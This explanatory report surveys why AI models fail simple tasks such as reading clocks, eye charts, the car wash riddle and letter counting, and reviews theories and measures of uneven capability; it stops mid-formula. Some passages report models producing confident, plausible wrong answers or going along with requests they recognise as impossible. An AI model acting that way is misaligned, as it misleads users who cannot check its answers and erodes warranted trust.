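Here, Astra writes a program that draws the picture instead of using an image generator, so it can place exactly 35 objects or set an angle to the degree, but its pictures look less appealing than those from the best generators. GPT-Image-2.5 has the highest rating for looks but satisfies far fewer prompts than Astra. Still, the models that people prefer in blind votes generally also do better on GenOlympiad. Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are hard for current models, so none of these scores is an error rate for everyday requests.

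The way diffusion models learn is one likely reason an image can look good and still be inaccurate. The training program measures the network's error over the whole picture. Lighting and texture affect nearly all of it, but a clock hand covers only a small area, so pointing it at the wrong numeral adds little to the total error.

### Do planning and checking help?

Hu and colleagues tested how much it helps to have a language model plan the picture first. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, which raised the share of fully correct pictures from 14.9% to 33.0%. The gain was largest on prompts that require working something out, where the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. One such prompt calls for 23 dice that add up to 131, and a language model can choose the numbers before any drawing starts. On spatial and three-dimensional prompts, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.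 A smaller model built for rewriting prompts made almost no difference overall.

Other systems check their own work. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes one that draws a picture, looks at it and edits it. The paper includes pictures the system made for requests such as five blue pigs and seven blue flowers, but these are selected examples, so they can't show how often the method works.

Planning and better models have largely fixed errors in simple scenes, but longer descriptions still cause many. With expanded prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image satisfied 96.7% of GenEval's short prompts but only 32.3% of GenEval 2's, though the newer prompts also include larger counts and harder relations. Many current models still get clocks wrong, even though the request is short, and describing the hands in more detail did not help. A written plan helps only if the image generator can turn it into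 the right shapes and angles. Cazzaniga's diagram supplied those angles directly, as Astra's code does, which is probably why both worked better than a more detailed description.

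## Which simple tasks do the strongest models fail, and can people foresee it?

AI models that read clocks tend to answer "10:10", the same time that image generators tend to draw. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that GPT-5 gave this answer for more than 20% of photographs of real clocks, although few of the clocks showed that time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, did so for 73% of them. Critics of language models often cite three other elementary tasks: a question about a car wash, arithmetic problems with an irrelevant detail, and counting the letters in a word. Only some of these errors have become rare, and users are often poor at guessing which.

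### Clocks and eye charts

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with results for eleven models and five human readers. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while the people read 89.1%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that 61.7% of the clocks were not read correctly by any model. The median error was three minutes for people, one hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest. Random guessing would also give a median error of three hours, because the distance between two random times on a 12-hour dial is equally likely to be anything from zero to six hours.

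Scores then rose quickly. An undated leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists a best score of 39.4%. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 High had reached 50.6%, the figure that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports alongside the olympiad gold medal. In September 2026 Illingworth gave the best score as 66.7%, so the best model still misread one clock in three. These figures may not come from exactly the same test, since Claude Opus 4.1 scored 5.6% at ClockBench's launch and 8.3% on the later leaderboard, and the human score moved from 89.1% to 90.7%. These differences are too small to explain a rise of more than 50 points in the best score.

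Training on clock images could explain some of the rise in ClockBench scores. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 study in which researchers trained models further on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar styles, but not on real photographs or on dials with distorted shapes or thinner hands. If companies have added clock images to their training data, ClockBench scores may have risen faster than models' general ability to read dials.

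Indirect evidence suggests that even recent models read clocks imprecisely. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* trained an image generator to draw clocks at requested times, then had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small network built only for reading clocks check the results. A picture passed if both hands were within six degrees of their requested positions, which is how far the minute hand moves in one minute.

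| Reader | Pictures passed, quarter-hour times | Pictures passed, other times |
|---|---|---|
| Small clock-reading network | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

According to the specialized network's readings, the generator drew quarter-hour times and other times equally well. If that is right, GPT-5.6 misread at least a quarter of the pictures showing other times. A reader that rounds to the nearest five minutes would produce this pattern, since it would get 3:15 right and 3:17 wrong. The human annotators read only quarter-hour clocks, so nobody has confirmed the specialized network's readings of the others.

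Reading an eye chart is simpler, because the reader only has to say which way each symbol points. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (July 2026) tested models from four companies on charts of 61 symbols each, in a fast mode and in a mode with longer reasoning.

| Model family | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
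| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

Testing GPT alone would have suggested that the problem was almost solved, but Gemini was wrong more than half the time in fast mode. Longer reasoning helped Grok enormously and made GPT slightly worse. Gemini's last place is surprising because Google's models held the top three places on MMMU's college-level diagram questions in February 2026, though the two tests may have used different versions of the models.

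### The car wash

Many models recommend walking when a user wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) sorted the wrong answers from a series of trials in February 2026. About 70% treated the question as being only about distance, and another 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. The remaining 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking, including one that also recommended driving the car through the wash bay on arrival.

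*The Model Says Walk* (2026) made seven models answer immediately and compared the probabilities they gave to "walk" and "drive". Six favored "walk" on all six phrasings of the car wash question, by an average ratio of at least 9 to 1. The seventh, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, favored "drive" every time. Across the car wash and two similar scenarios, it got 16 of 18 questions right, while the other six models together got 9 of 108.

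The researchers also varied the distance and compared the answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop. The models leaned more toward driving as the distance grew for both errands, and at any given distance they leaned more toward driving for the car wash. The purpose of the trip therefore affected their answers, but not enough to make them choose driving when the distance was short.

These models had no chance to reason first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a full answer and varied the instructions before the question. With only a short instruction to reason in structured steps, the model correctly recommended driving in all 20 trials and then in all 100 further trials. When the researchers placed the same instruction inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with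 one and in none with the other. Only two of the six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

A single riddle is weak evidence of common sense in general, and companies can easily train a model on it once it becomes famous. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, SaliTrap, with 1,145 requests that hide something impossible among numbers and practical details. Examples include carrying water with a slotted spoon and lighting a lighter 50 meters under water. To pass, a model must point out the problem and not give a plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of twelve models with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%.

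Those scores greatly overstate how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues tried each request on a strong reasoning model, rewrote the ones it handled well, and kept the ones it failed. They say the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur. It still shows that common-sense errors are easy to find in models that are very good at mathematics.

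### Arithmetic with a detail that doesn't matter

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) added irrelevant clauses to grade-school math problems and found that most models turned these clauses into calculations. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five and answered 185.

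In September 2026, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* repeated the test with a control. For each misleading clause, the researchers wrote a neutral one that contained the same number but gave no reason to calculate with it. When models wrote out their working, the neutral clause lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the misleading clause by about 10. Filler without numbers had no measurable effect. So about half of the misleading clause's effect came from the extra number, and the rest came from the clause seeming to give a reason to use it.

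The two studies tested different models on differently written problems, so the smaller drop alone does not prove progress. Research on the mechanisms inside models also usually uses open models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones.

Some apparent failures may also come from faulty questions rather than model errors. Both studies build on GSM8K, a set of school problems for which Stanford HAI reports an invalid-question rate of 42%. The label on its chart suggests that this is the share among the 50 questions a statistical method flagged as most suspicious, in which case the rate for the whole set would be much lower.

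People also make this kind of mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the children combined the numbers to produce an age. Most adults would notice that the question can't be answered from the information given.

### Counting letters

In 2024 several leading models, including GPT-4o, answered that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. A model receives text in chunks of several letters, so its input doesn't show the spelling directly. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released that September, could usually avoid the error by writing the word out one letter at a time. But in August 2025, users of the newly released GPT-5 found that it sometimes counted three b's in "blueberry" instead of two when it answered without longer reasoning.

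"Strawberry" is no longer a useful test of letter counting, because the correct answer appears all over the internet and a model can repeat it without counting. A fair test would use words or random strings that nobody has discussed, and would record whether the model reasoned before answering. A model allowed to run code can count the letters in any word with a one-line program.

### What has been fixed

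The table gives an early and a recent result for each task. Where the human column has a dash, there is no comparable score.

| Task | Early result | People | Recent result | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading clocks | 13.3%, best of 11 models (September 2025) | 89.1% | 66.7%, best model (September 2026) | No, but much improved |
| Eye charts | 43.0% to 97.0% in fast mode (July 2026) | — | 64.4% to 96.6% in thinking mode, same study | In some models |
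| Car wash | Six of seven models preferred "walk" (March 2026) | — | 0% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the prompt (March 2026) | Only with suitable prompts |
| Hidden impossibilities | 54.8%, Claude Opus 4.7, on selected questions (July 2026) | — | Same | No |
| Irrelevant clause | Accuracy down by up to 65% (October 2024) | — | Accuracy down by about 10 points (September 2026) | Unclear for the best models |
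| Counting letters | GPT-4o wrong on "strawberry" (2024) | — | Reliable when the model runs code | Mostly, with reasoning or code |

The studies of the car wash and of hidden impossibilities came out before GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the newest models still make these errors. One correct answer from a new model wouldn't show this either, given how much Sonnet's results varied.

### Errors that come and go

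Asking a model again after a wrong answer helps only if the error is occasional. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and a program takes the majority of three independent answers, the majority is right 97% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time, as Sonnet was with one of the long prompts, the majority is right just 22% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. With the other long prompt, Sonnet failed all 20 trials, so repetition would rarely have produced even one correct answer. Asking again doesn't fix the "10:10" habit either, because the model falls back on the same wrong time.

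Even after 100 correct answers in 100 trials, a model's true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. That hardly matters to one user with a question about a car wash, but it matters a great deal to a company whose software makes the same kind of decision a million times.

Some newer benchmarks report consistency directly. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models three times on each of 161 questions about scientific images, a far harder task than reading clocks. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 questions answered correctly in all three runs, two more than GPT-6 Astra. The models differed much more in how consistently they solved questions than in how many they could solve at least once, so a benchmark that gave credit for any success in three attempts would hide most of the difference between them.

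The models in this test could run code and use tools to inspect the images, but they often answered wrongly even after long inspection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about the same, 60% against 59%. Code solves letter counting because the program receives the exact letters. It helps less with a picture if the model fails to identify what to measure or misinterprets the image. A calculator wouldn't help with the car wash question either, because the error is in what the model calculates.

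### Are easy questions safe?

If models failed mainly on questions that people find hard, users could trust them with easy ones and check the rest. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested whether three families of models (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) fit this pattern. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. Each question had a difficulty level that followed human judgments. For addition, the level depended on the number of carries.

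The models made more errors on questions that people find harder, but even the largest ones, including GPT-4, still failed some of the easiest. When older models failed, they often avoided the question, for instance by giving an irrelevant reply, whereas the larger models with more training in following instructions usually gave a plausible but wrong answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. There was no level of difficulty at which either the models made no errors or people reliably caught them.

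The newer models answered more questions correctly overall. The title calls them "less reliable" because when they couldn't answer a question, they were less likely to make that obvious. For a user who can't check the answers, this can be worse than a lower score.

The models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models. SaliTrap's questions rely on everyday knowledge, so it offers a partial comparison within newer model families. Scores rose from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 54.8% for Opus 4.7, and from 41.2% for GPT-5.4 to 45.5% for GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 14.4%, below the 23.8% of the older DeepSeek-R1. Newer models also still show plausible compliance. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, went along with 86.2% of the requests it recognized as impossible.

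This doesn't repeat Zhou's study, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a model had failed. A repeat would ask current models an ordinary sample of easy questions, each one many times. Their error rate would probably be much lower than GPT-4's. Whether it would be low enough for people to stop checking the answers depends on the consequences of an error.

### How people judge what a model can do

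Most users don't test a model systematically, but see it answer a few questions and infer what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these inferences. They showed people whether someone or something had answered one question correctly, then asked whether they expected the same respondent to get another question right. They collected about 19,000 judgments across 79 kinds of task, from high-school subjects to logic puzzles.

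People's inferences were consistent enough for software to predict them, but language models often don't perform as people expect. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a smaller one on the questions people choose to give it.

To see how this can happen, suppose a large model gets 90% of all questions right and a small one 70%, and a careful user gives each model only the questions it seems nearly certain to get right. The small model makes obvious mistakes, so the user learns to give it only a few simple questions, and it gets 95% of those right. The large model answers hard questions impressively, so the user trusts it with nearly every question that looks easier. If its errors happen to fall among those easier questions, it may get only 85% right. The large model then has a higher error rate on the questions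 it is given, because the user understands its limits less well.

Such inferences work better with people, whose abilities tend to go together. Asking a model about a fact in isolation can also mislead. Wu and colleagues took cases where models had gone along with an impossible request and asked them about the underlying fact on its own. The models often answered correctly. So a user could confirm that a model knows water runs through a slotted spoon and still get a plan for carrying water with one.

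The people in Vafa's study made their judgments in the early years of chatbots, and users may since have learned to treat chatbots differently from people. But new models arrive every few months, and a user who has learned one model's weak spots can't assume the next one shares them. On the eye chart, switching modes within a single product changed its accuracy by up to 32 points.

### The consultants

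The study that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" measured how much such misjudgments hurt performance at work. In 2023 Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Each consultant first completed a task without AI to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing good prompts.

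About half of the consultants got a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to be able to do. They had to invent a new shoe for a neglected market and prepare its launch, in 18 steps that included proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. The answers written with AI were also more alike, as with the short stories described earlier.

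The researchers gave the other consultants a case that looked about as hard but was designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to advise a company's chief executive which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from staff interviews. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, and only someone who read the interviews carefully would see why.

| Condition | Consultants who chose the right brand |
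|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | about 70% |
| GPT-4 with the introduction | about 60% |

On average, having GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. Most of these consultants could have solved the case on their own, so some of them got it wrong because they used the tool. The introduction to prompting didn't prevent this, and may have encouraged them to rely on GPT-4 more. Graders rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly even when the recommendations were wrong, so a manager who read only the final memo would have had trouble spotting the mistake.

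The case shows how people behaved when GPT-4 was wrong, but not how often it was wrong in a consultant's ordinary work, because the researchers had looked for a task it would fail. GPT-4 was also only a few months old at the time, and many of the consultants had little experience with it.

Models have improved so much since 2023 that neither task shows what AI can do now. Later models are much better at work like comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes, and one of them might well solve the brand case. The gains on the shoe task may also be out of date, since a current model could perhaps do most of it alone. The result about people is more likely to last. Experienced professionals with a financial incentive to do well accepted a fluent wrong answer to a problem within their own competence. As models improve, they make such errors less often, so users have fewer chances to learn where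 the errors occur and less reason to keep checking. Testing whether people now catch them more often would require a new case that current models fail and consultants can solve.

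## Why are capabilities so uneven?

Knowing what causes a model's errors would help users anticipate them. Moravec used evolution to explain why people find seeing easier than algebra. But evolution did not shape language models, so their strengths and weaknesses must come from how developers build and train them. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute to the same failure.

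### Common and rare text

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". Anyone who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12 by the same method. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

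In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace such errors to training on internet text, where a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is likely text. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter too, but less. Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks largely confirmed these predictions. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

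| Task | What varied | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | the input | 21% | 11% |

The effect of the answer follows from Bayes' rule. A model that predicts text should favor the output with the highest value of

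P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. Only one sentence fits a coded message exactly, so the second factor would make no difference to a model that had learned the cipher perfectly. A model that has learned it imperfectly gives wrong sentences some chance of fitting. Suppose the correct sentence is odd and fits nine times as well as a wrong but natural one, which is twenty times as common. The wrong sentence is then more probable, by 20 to 9. If the model had learned the cipher well enough for the correct sentence to fit a thousand times as well, the correct one would be more probable, by 50 to 1.

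McCoy and colleagues asked the models for direct answers, and they acknowledge that working step by step can raise the scores considerably. They don't claim that models are incapable of the rare tasks, or that models apply Bayes' rule internally.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, closed some of the gaps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But the rarer task took far more reasoning, and on harder problems the model was less accurate at rarer tasks. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

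This is good evidence, because the researchers derived their predictions from the training method and compared tasks that the same simple procedure can solve. But o1-preview dates from September 2024, so the effect may be much smaller in 2026 models.

### Did added games improve GPT-4's chess?

Andrej Karpathy uses chess to argue that a model's strengths depend on what companies choose to train it on. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which he attributes to additional chess games in the training data. Users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing", he says in a passage quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. A machine-written summary of his 2026 interview on the subject, reposted by MarketNews, gives the added data only as a possible reason for the improvement.

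OpenAI has confirmed part of this account. Its December 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, quoted in Willison (2024), says that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. The quoted passage doesn't specify how many games there were, whether GPT-3.5 had fewer, or how much they helped. Karpathy's explanation is plausible but still anecdotal.

Training on chess text alone can produce some skill. The LessWrong page *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy* describes a network with 50 million parameters that learned only to predict the next character in records of 5 million games. The network reached a rating of about 1300. Testing Karpathy's claim about a general model would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the added games and one without. The large difference between the instruct and chat versions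 of GPT-3.5, described earlier, suggests that later training also matters.

### Answers that a program can check

After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further by having it attempt problems. For a programming task, the model writes many solutions and a program tests each one. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. No person has to write a solution or judge the result, so the training can continue as long as there are suitable problems. The same method works for mathematics problems with known answers, but no program can reliably judge whether an essay is good.

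Karpathy described this method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, as the major new stage of training in 2025. He said that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026 he wrote that AI had advanced so fast at programming because tests can check code, and because the skill is so valuable to business customers that AI companies assign the largest share of their teams to improving it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

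These two reasons are hard to separate in code, which is both easy to check and valuable, but chess and clocks help to separate them. A program can check chess moves perfectly and draw any number of clocks with known times, yet the best language models play chess like club players and still misread many clocks. So being able to check answers doesn't make a model good at a task unless a company uses those checks in training. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model using Stockfish's scores for its chess moves, the model improved greatly.

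The summary of Karpathy's interview gives a rough formula in which a capability spike is the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. None of the four has a unit, so the formula can fit almost any result after the fact. Taken literally, it is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4's chess ability, which has little economic value.

It is less clear how far the gains spread to other fields. The o1 results suggest the gains extend to some unusual puzzles, but OpenAI hasn't published what it trained o1 on, so its training may have included similar puzzles. Earlier examples show less spread. Models that excel at mathematics still planned to carry water in a slotted spoon, and longer reasoning made GPT slightly worse at reading eye charts. Reasoning seems to help most when a model already has the relevant information and needs to work through it carefully. Researchers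 could test how far the gains spread directly by training copies of one model with and without mathematics and code rewards, then comparing them on writing, vision and everyday judgment.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) gives a theory of when such gains should spread. Each training step changes a model's settings, and some changes improve a particular ability more than others do. If the changes that improve programming also improve planning, training on one helps the other. If they make planning worse, training on one harms the other. If they have no effect on planning, the two abilities compete for a limited amount of training. The theory defines these cases precisely but does not establish which real abilities fall into each. That also depends on how researchers divide a model's behavior into abilities, and Shu and Wei acknowledge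 that there is no single correct way to do this.

### The form of the input

Models receive text in chunks, which people often blame for errors in counting letters, but this can't be the whole explanation. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the chunks hide the spelling by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words, each of which reaches the model as a single chunk. The models got 99.8% and 99.9% right, so they had evidently learned the spellings.

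More recent results also show that the format makes counting harder but not impossible. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models each answered five letter-counting questions 100 times. Accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no errors in either setting, while the other four improved from an average of 70.5% to 99.0%. There were only five questions, and the answers may have been in some models' training data.

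### Checking one's own work

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs. The researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to write a web page where a user could practice three checkmate-in-one puzzles. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but none could reliably complete the whole task. The most common failure was an invalid chess position. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which the rules make impossible.

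The researchers then worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told it what was wrong, but it kept proposing bad positions. The program already included chess software that could have tested each position, but the agent did not use it to test them. Poor chess skill can explain the first bad position, but not why the agent kept using the same approach after several failures. A beginner at programming might struggle to make the pieces movable, but would probably check that the exercises worked.

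Mineault and colleagues conclude that the models could not monitor their own performance or change strategy when one failed. They acknowledge that newer models may no longer fail this task. They also point to the models' lack of lasting learning. A teenager can learn to drive in a dozen hours of practice, whereas a model needs retraining on very large datasets to absorb new information. Unless other software stores a user's correction, the model may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

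One explanation is that training data mostly record what people produced, and seldom how they produced it. An author who checks a chess position and discards it publishes only the position that worked. Its proponents suggest training models on people's spoken thoughts, eye movements and brain activity during complicated tasks, starting with about 500 hours of recordings. Nobody has yet shown that this would make a large model's abilities more even. Training with verifiable rewards might also teach models to check their work without human recordings, since attempts that include a check should succeed more often.

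Mineault and colleagues find further support in results from METR, a research organization that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had the same chance on tasks that take a person about 16 hours, 240 times as long. METR also estimates the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time.

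If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about 32% (log 0.8 / log 0.5) of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The actual figure for models has stayed near 20% since GPT-4, and for people it is about 4%. A lower percentage means that success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer, as one would expect from someone who notices and corrects mistakes. Mineault and colleagues infer that newer models make fewer errors per step but are no better at recovering from them.

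The percentages have another possible explanation. If some long tasks are easy and some short ones are hard, success will also fall gradually with length, even without error correction. The chess example is therefore more direct evidence about self-monitoring, though it is only one task.

### Gans's gaps in knowledge

The economist Joshua Gans has a simple mathematical model of why reliability varies so much between similar tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places tasks along a line, with similar ones close together. An AI system knows the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing a straight line between neighboring points. The correct answers wander randomly between those points, so the estimates are less reliable far from a known answer. For a task at x, between known answers at a and b, the expected squared error is

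(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. Its maximum is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and 4 × 4/8 = 2 in a gap of length 8. A user who sees only the questions can't tell which gap a task falls in.

Users can meet the large gaps more often than an average score suggests. Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A user who can tolerate an average of 6 meters would wrongly accept the system based on the 5-meter average.

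The effect is larger when the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ long, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task is 2/λ long on average. The average error within a gap is one-sixth of its length, so the expected error is 2/λ × 1/6 = 1/(3λ), twice the error for a gap of average length.

Doubling λ halves the expected error but leaves the relative unevenness the same. The bridge would have spans of 1 and 4 meters, and users would still cover 80% of the distance on the long ones. If users could see where the gaps are, they could instead rely on the system for the short spans and do something else for the long ones. Gans shows that knowing where the gaps are can make a system worth using even when relying on it for everything would do more harm than good.

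The result about scale depends on new knowledge arriving at random. A company that looks for weak spots can do better. In the bridge example, doubling the number of supports reduces the average span a user experiences from 6.8 to 3.4 meters. Putting all the new supports under the long spans would instead reduce it to about 2.5 meters and make the spans nearly equal.

Gans's model also leaves out failures to use knowledge a system already has. In the slotted-spoon cases, systems often answered correctly when asked about the underlying fact alone, so adding more facts would not obviously fix these errors.

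### Tsiokos's small networks

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) studied how networks learn and use intermediate facts. In each round of the task, a small network receives four weights distributed among five slots. The total weight in slot 1 counts as low, middle or high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low one turns it off, and a middle one leaves it unchanged. With the switch off, the next total in slot 1 has a 1/2 chance of being low and a 1/4 chance of being high. With the switch on, the chances are reversed. The network has to predict the chances for the next total, so it needs the current total in slot 1 and a memory of the switch, but it can ignore the other four slots.

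Tsiokos trained networks only on these predictions and then used probes to look for the totals in their internal activity. For slot 1, a simple probe read the total correctly on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the slots the networks could ignore, accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In another version of the task, where any slot could matter, probes read all five totals with 88–95% accuracy. The networks apparently learned the lower-level quantities where the task required them. A more flexible probe still read the unneeded totals correctly about 38% of the time, so training made that information harder to read without necessarily removing it.

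The networks' average error was tiny, but they failed badly on some sequences Tsiokos constructed. The worst predictions were about as wrong as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. In a later set of three networks, nearly all the misclassified boards had totals close to the boundary between two categories.

Further experiments tested whether networks that have information also use it. When Tsiokos fed a network's own learned totals into the part that made the predictions, misclassifications fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. The form of the information also mattered. Networks that received exact totals misclassified at most 2 of 24,435 boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. The networks in each comparison had the same training data, so gaps in the data can't explain these differences.

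Training could also damage what a network had already learned. Tsiokos started with networks that correctly calculated the totals for all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot. After one training step aimed only at improving predictions, three networks got 393, 5 and 518 of them right. This is an extreme example of the competition between abilities that Shu and Wei describe, though Tsiokos didn't establish exactly why it happened.

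These networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and some of their failures remain unexplained even when they received exact totals. Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way. Gans's model doesn't settle this, because it is a mathematical argument and not a measurement of any real system.

### Will more training remove the unevenness?

If the weak spots come from missing data and rewards, companies can supply both. This has already worked for some tasks. Letter counting is now nearly solved when models reason, and clock reading has improved a great deal. Karpathy calls the remaining problems "tractable, but they're still difficult" in Dwarkesh's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

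Melanie Mitchell and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever think capabilities are uneven because models generalize poorly, applying too little of what they learn to new situations. In a 2025 interview, Sutskever compared models to a student who becomes superb at programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, but who would probably have a worse career than someone who did well after 100 hours. Mitchell's example of a network that relied on rulers in the images to identify malignant skin lesions shows how a system can score well by learning something that won't help elsewhere.

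Both sides can accept that training on a weak spot usually improves it. They disagree about how much the improvement extends to tasks outside the training. Two experiments support Sutskever and Mitchell. AlphaZero learned to judge fortresses like those it had practiced but few others, and models trained on synthetic clock images improved on familiar dials but not on distorted ones. But both experiments used a small range of examples, and broader training may carry over better.

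Gans's model and Shu and Wei's theory both suggest that scale alone can improve performance while leaving much of the unevenness. Shu and Wei predict that a larger model with the same narrow objective will keep favoring the same abilities, but that adding objectives for neglected abilities will strengthen them. A company that did this for every weakness it found could remove most of the errors users now notice, even if its models still generalized poorly. It would then have to keep finding new weaknesses as people gave the models new kinds of work.

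## How can unevenness be measured?

Raw benchmark scores don't measure unevenness, so they can't show whether real models become more even as they improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 88% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, but only 41% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver must infer a rule from a few colored grids. The gap might mean only that the puzzles are harder for everyone.

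### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose comparing each score with human scores on the same task. If a model scores x, and people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, then

z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ))

The fraction counts how many human standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. The rest of the formula clips extreme values, so that with C = 3, a model 50 standard deviations above the average gets +3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's clipped scores across N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

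J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

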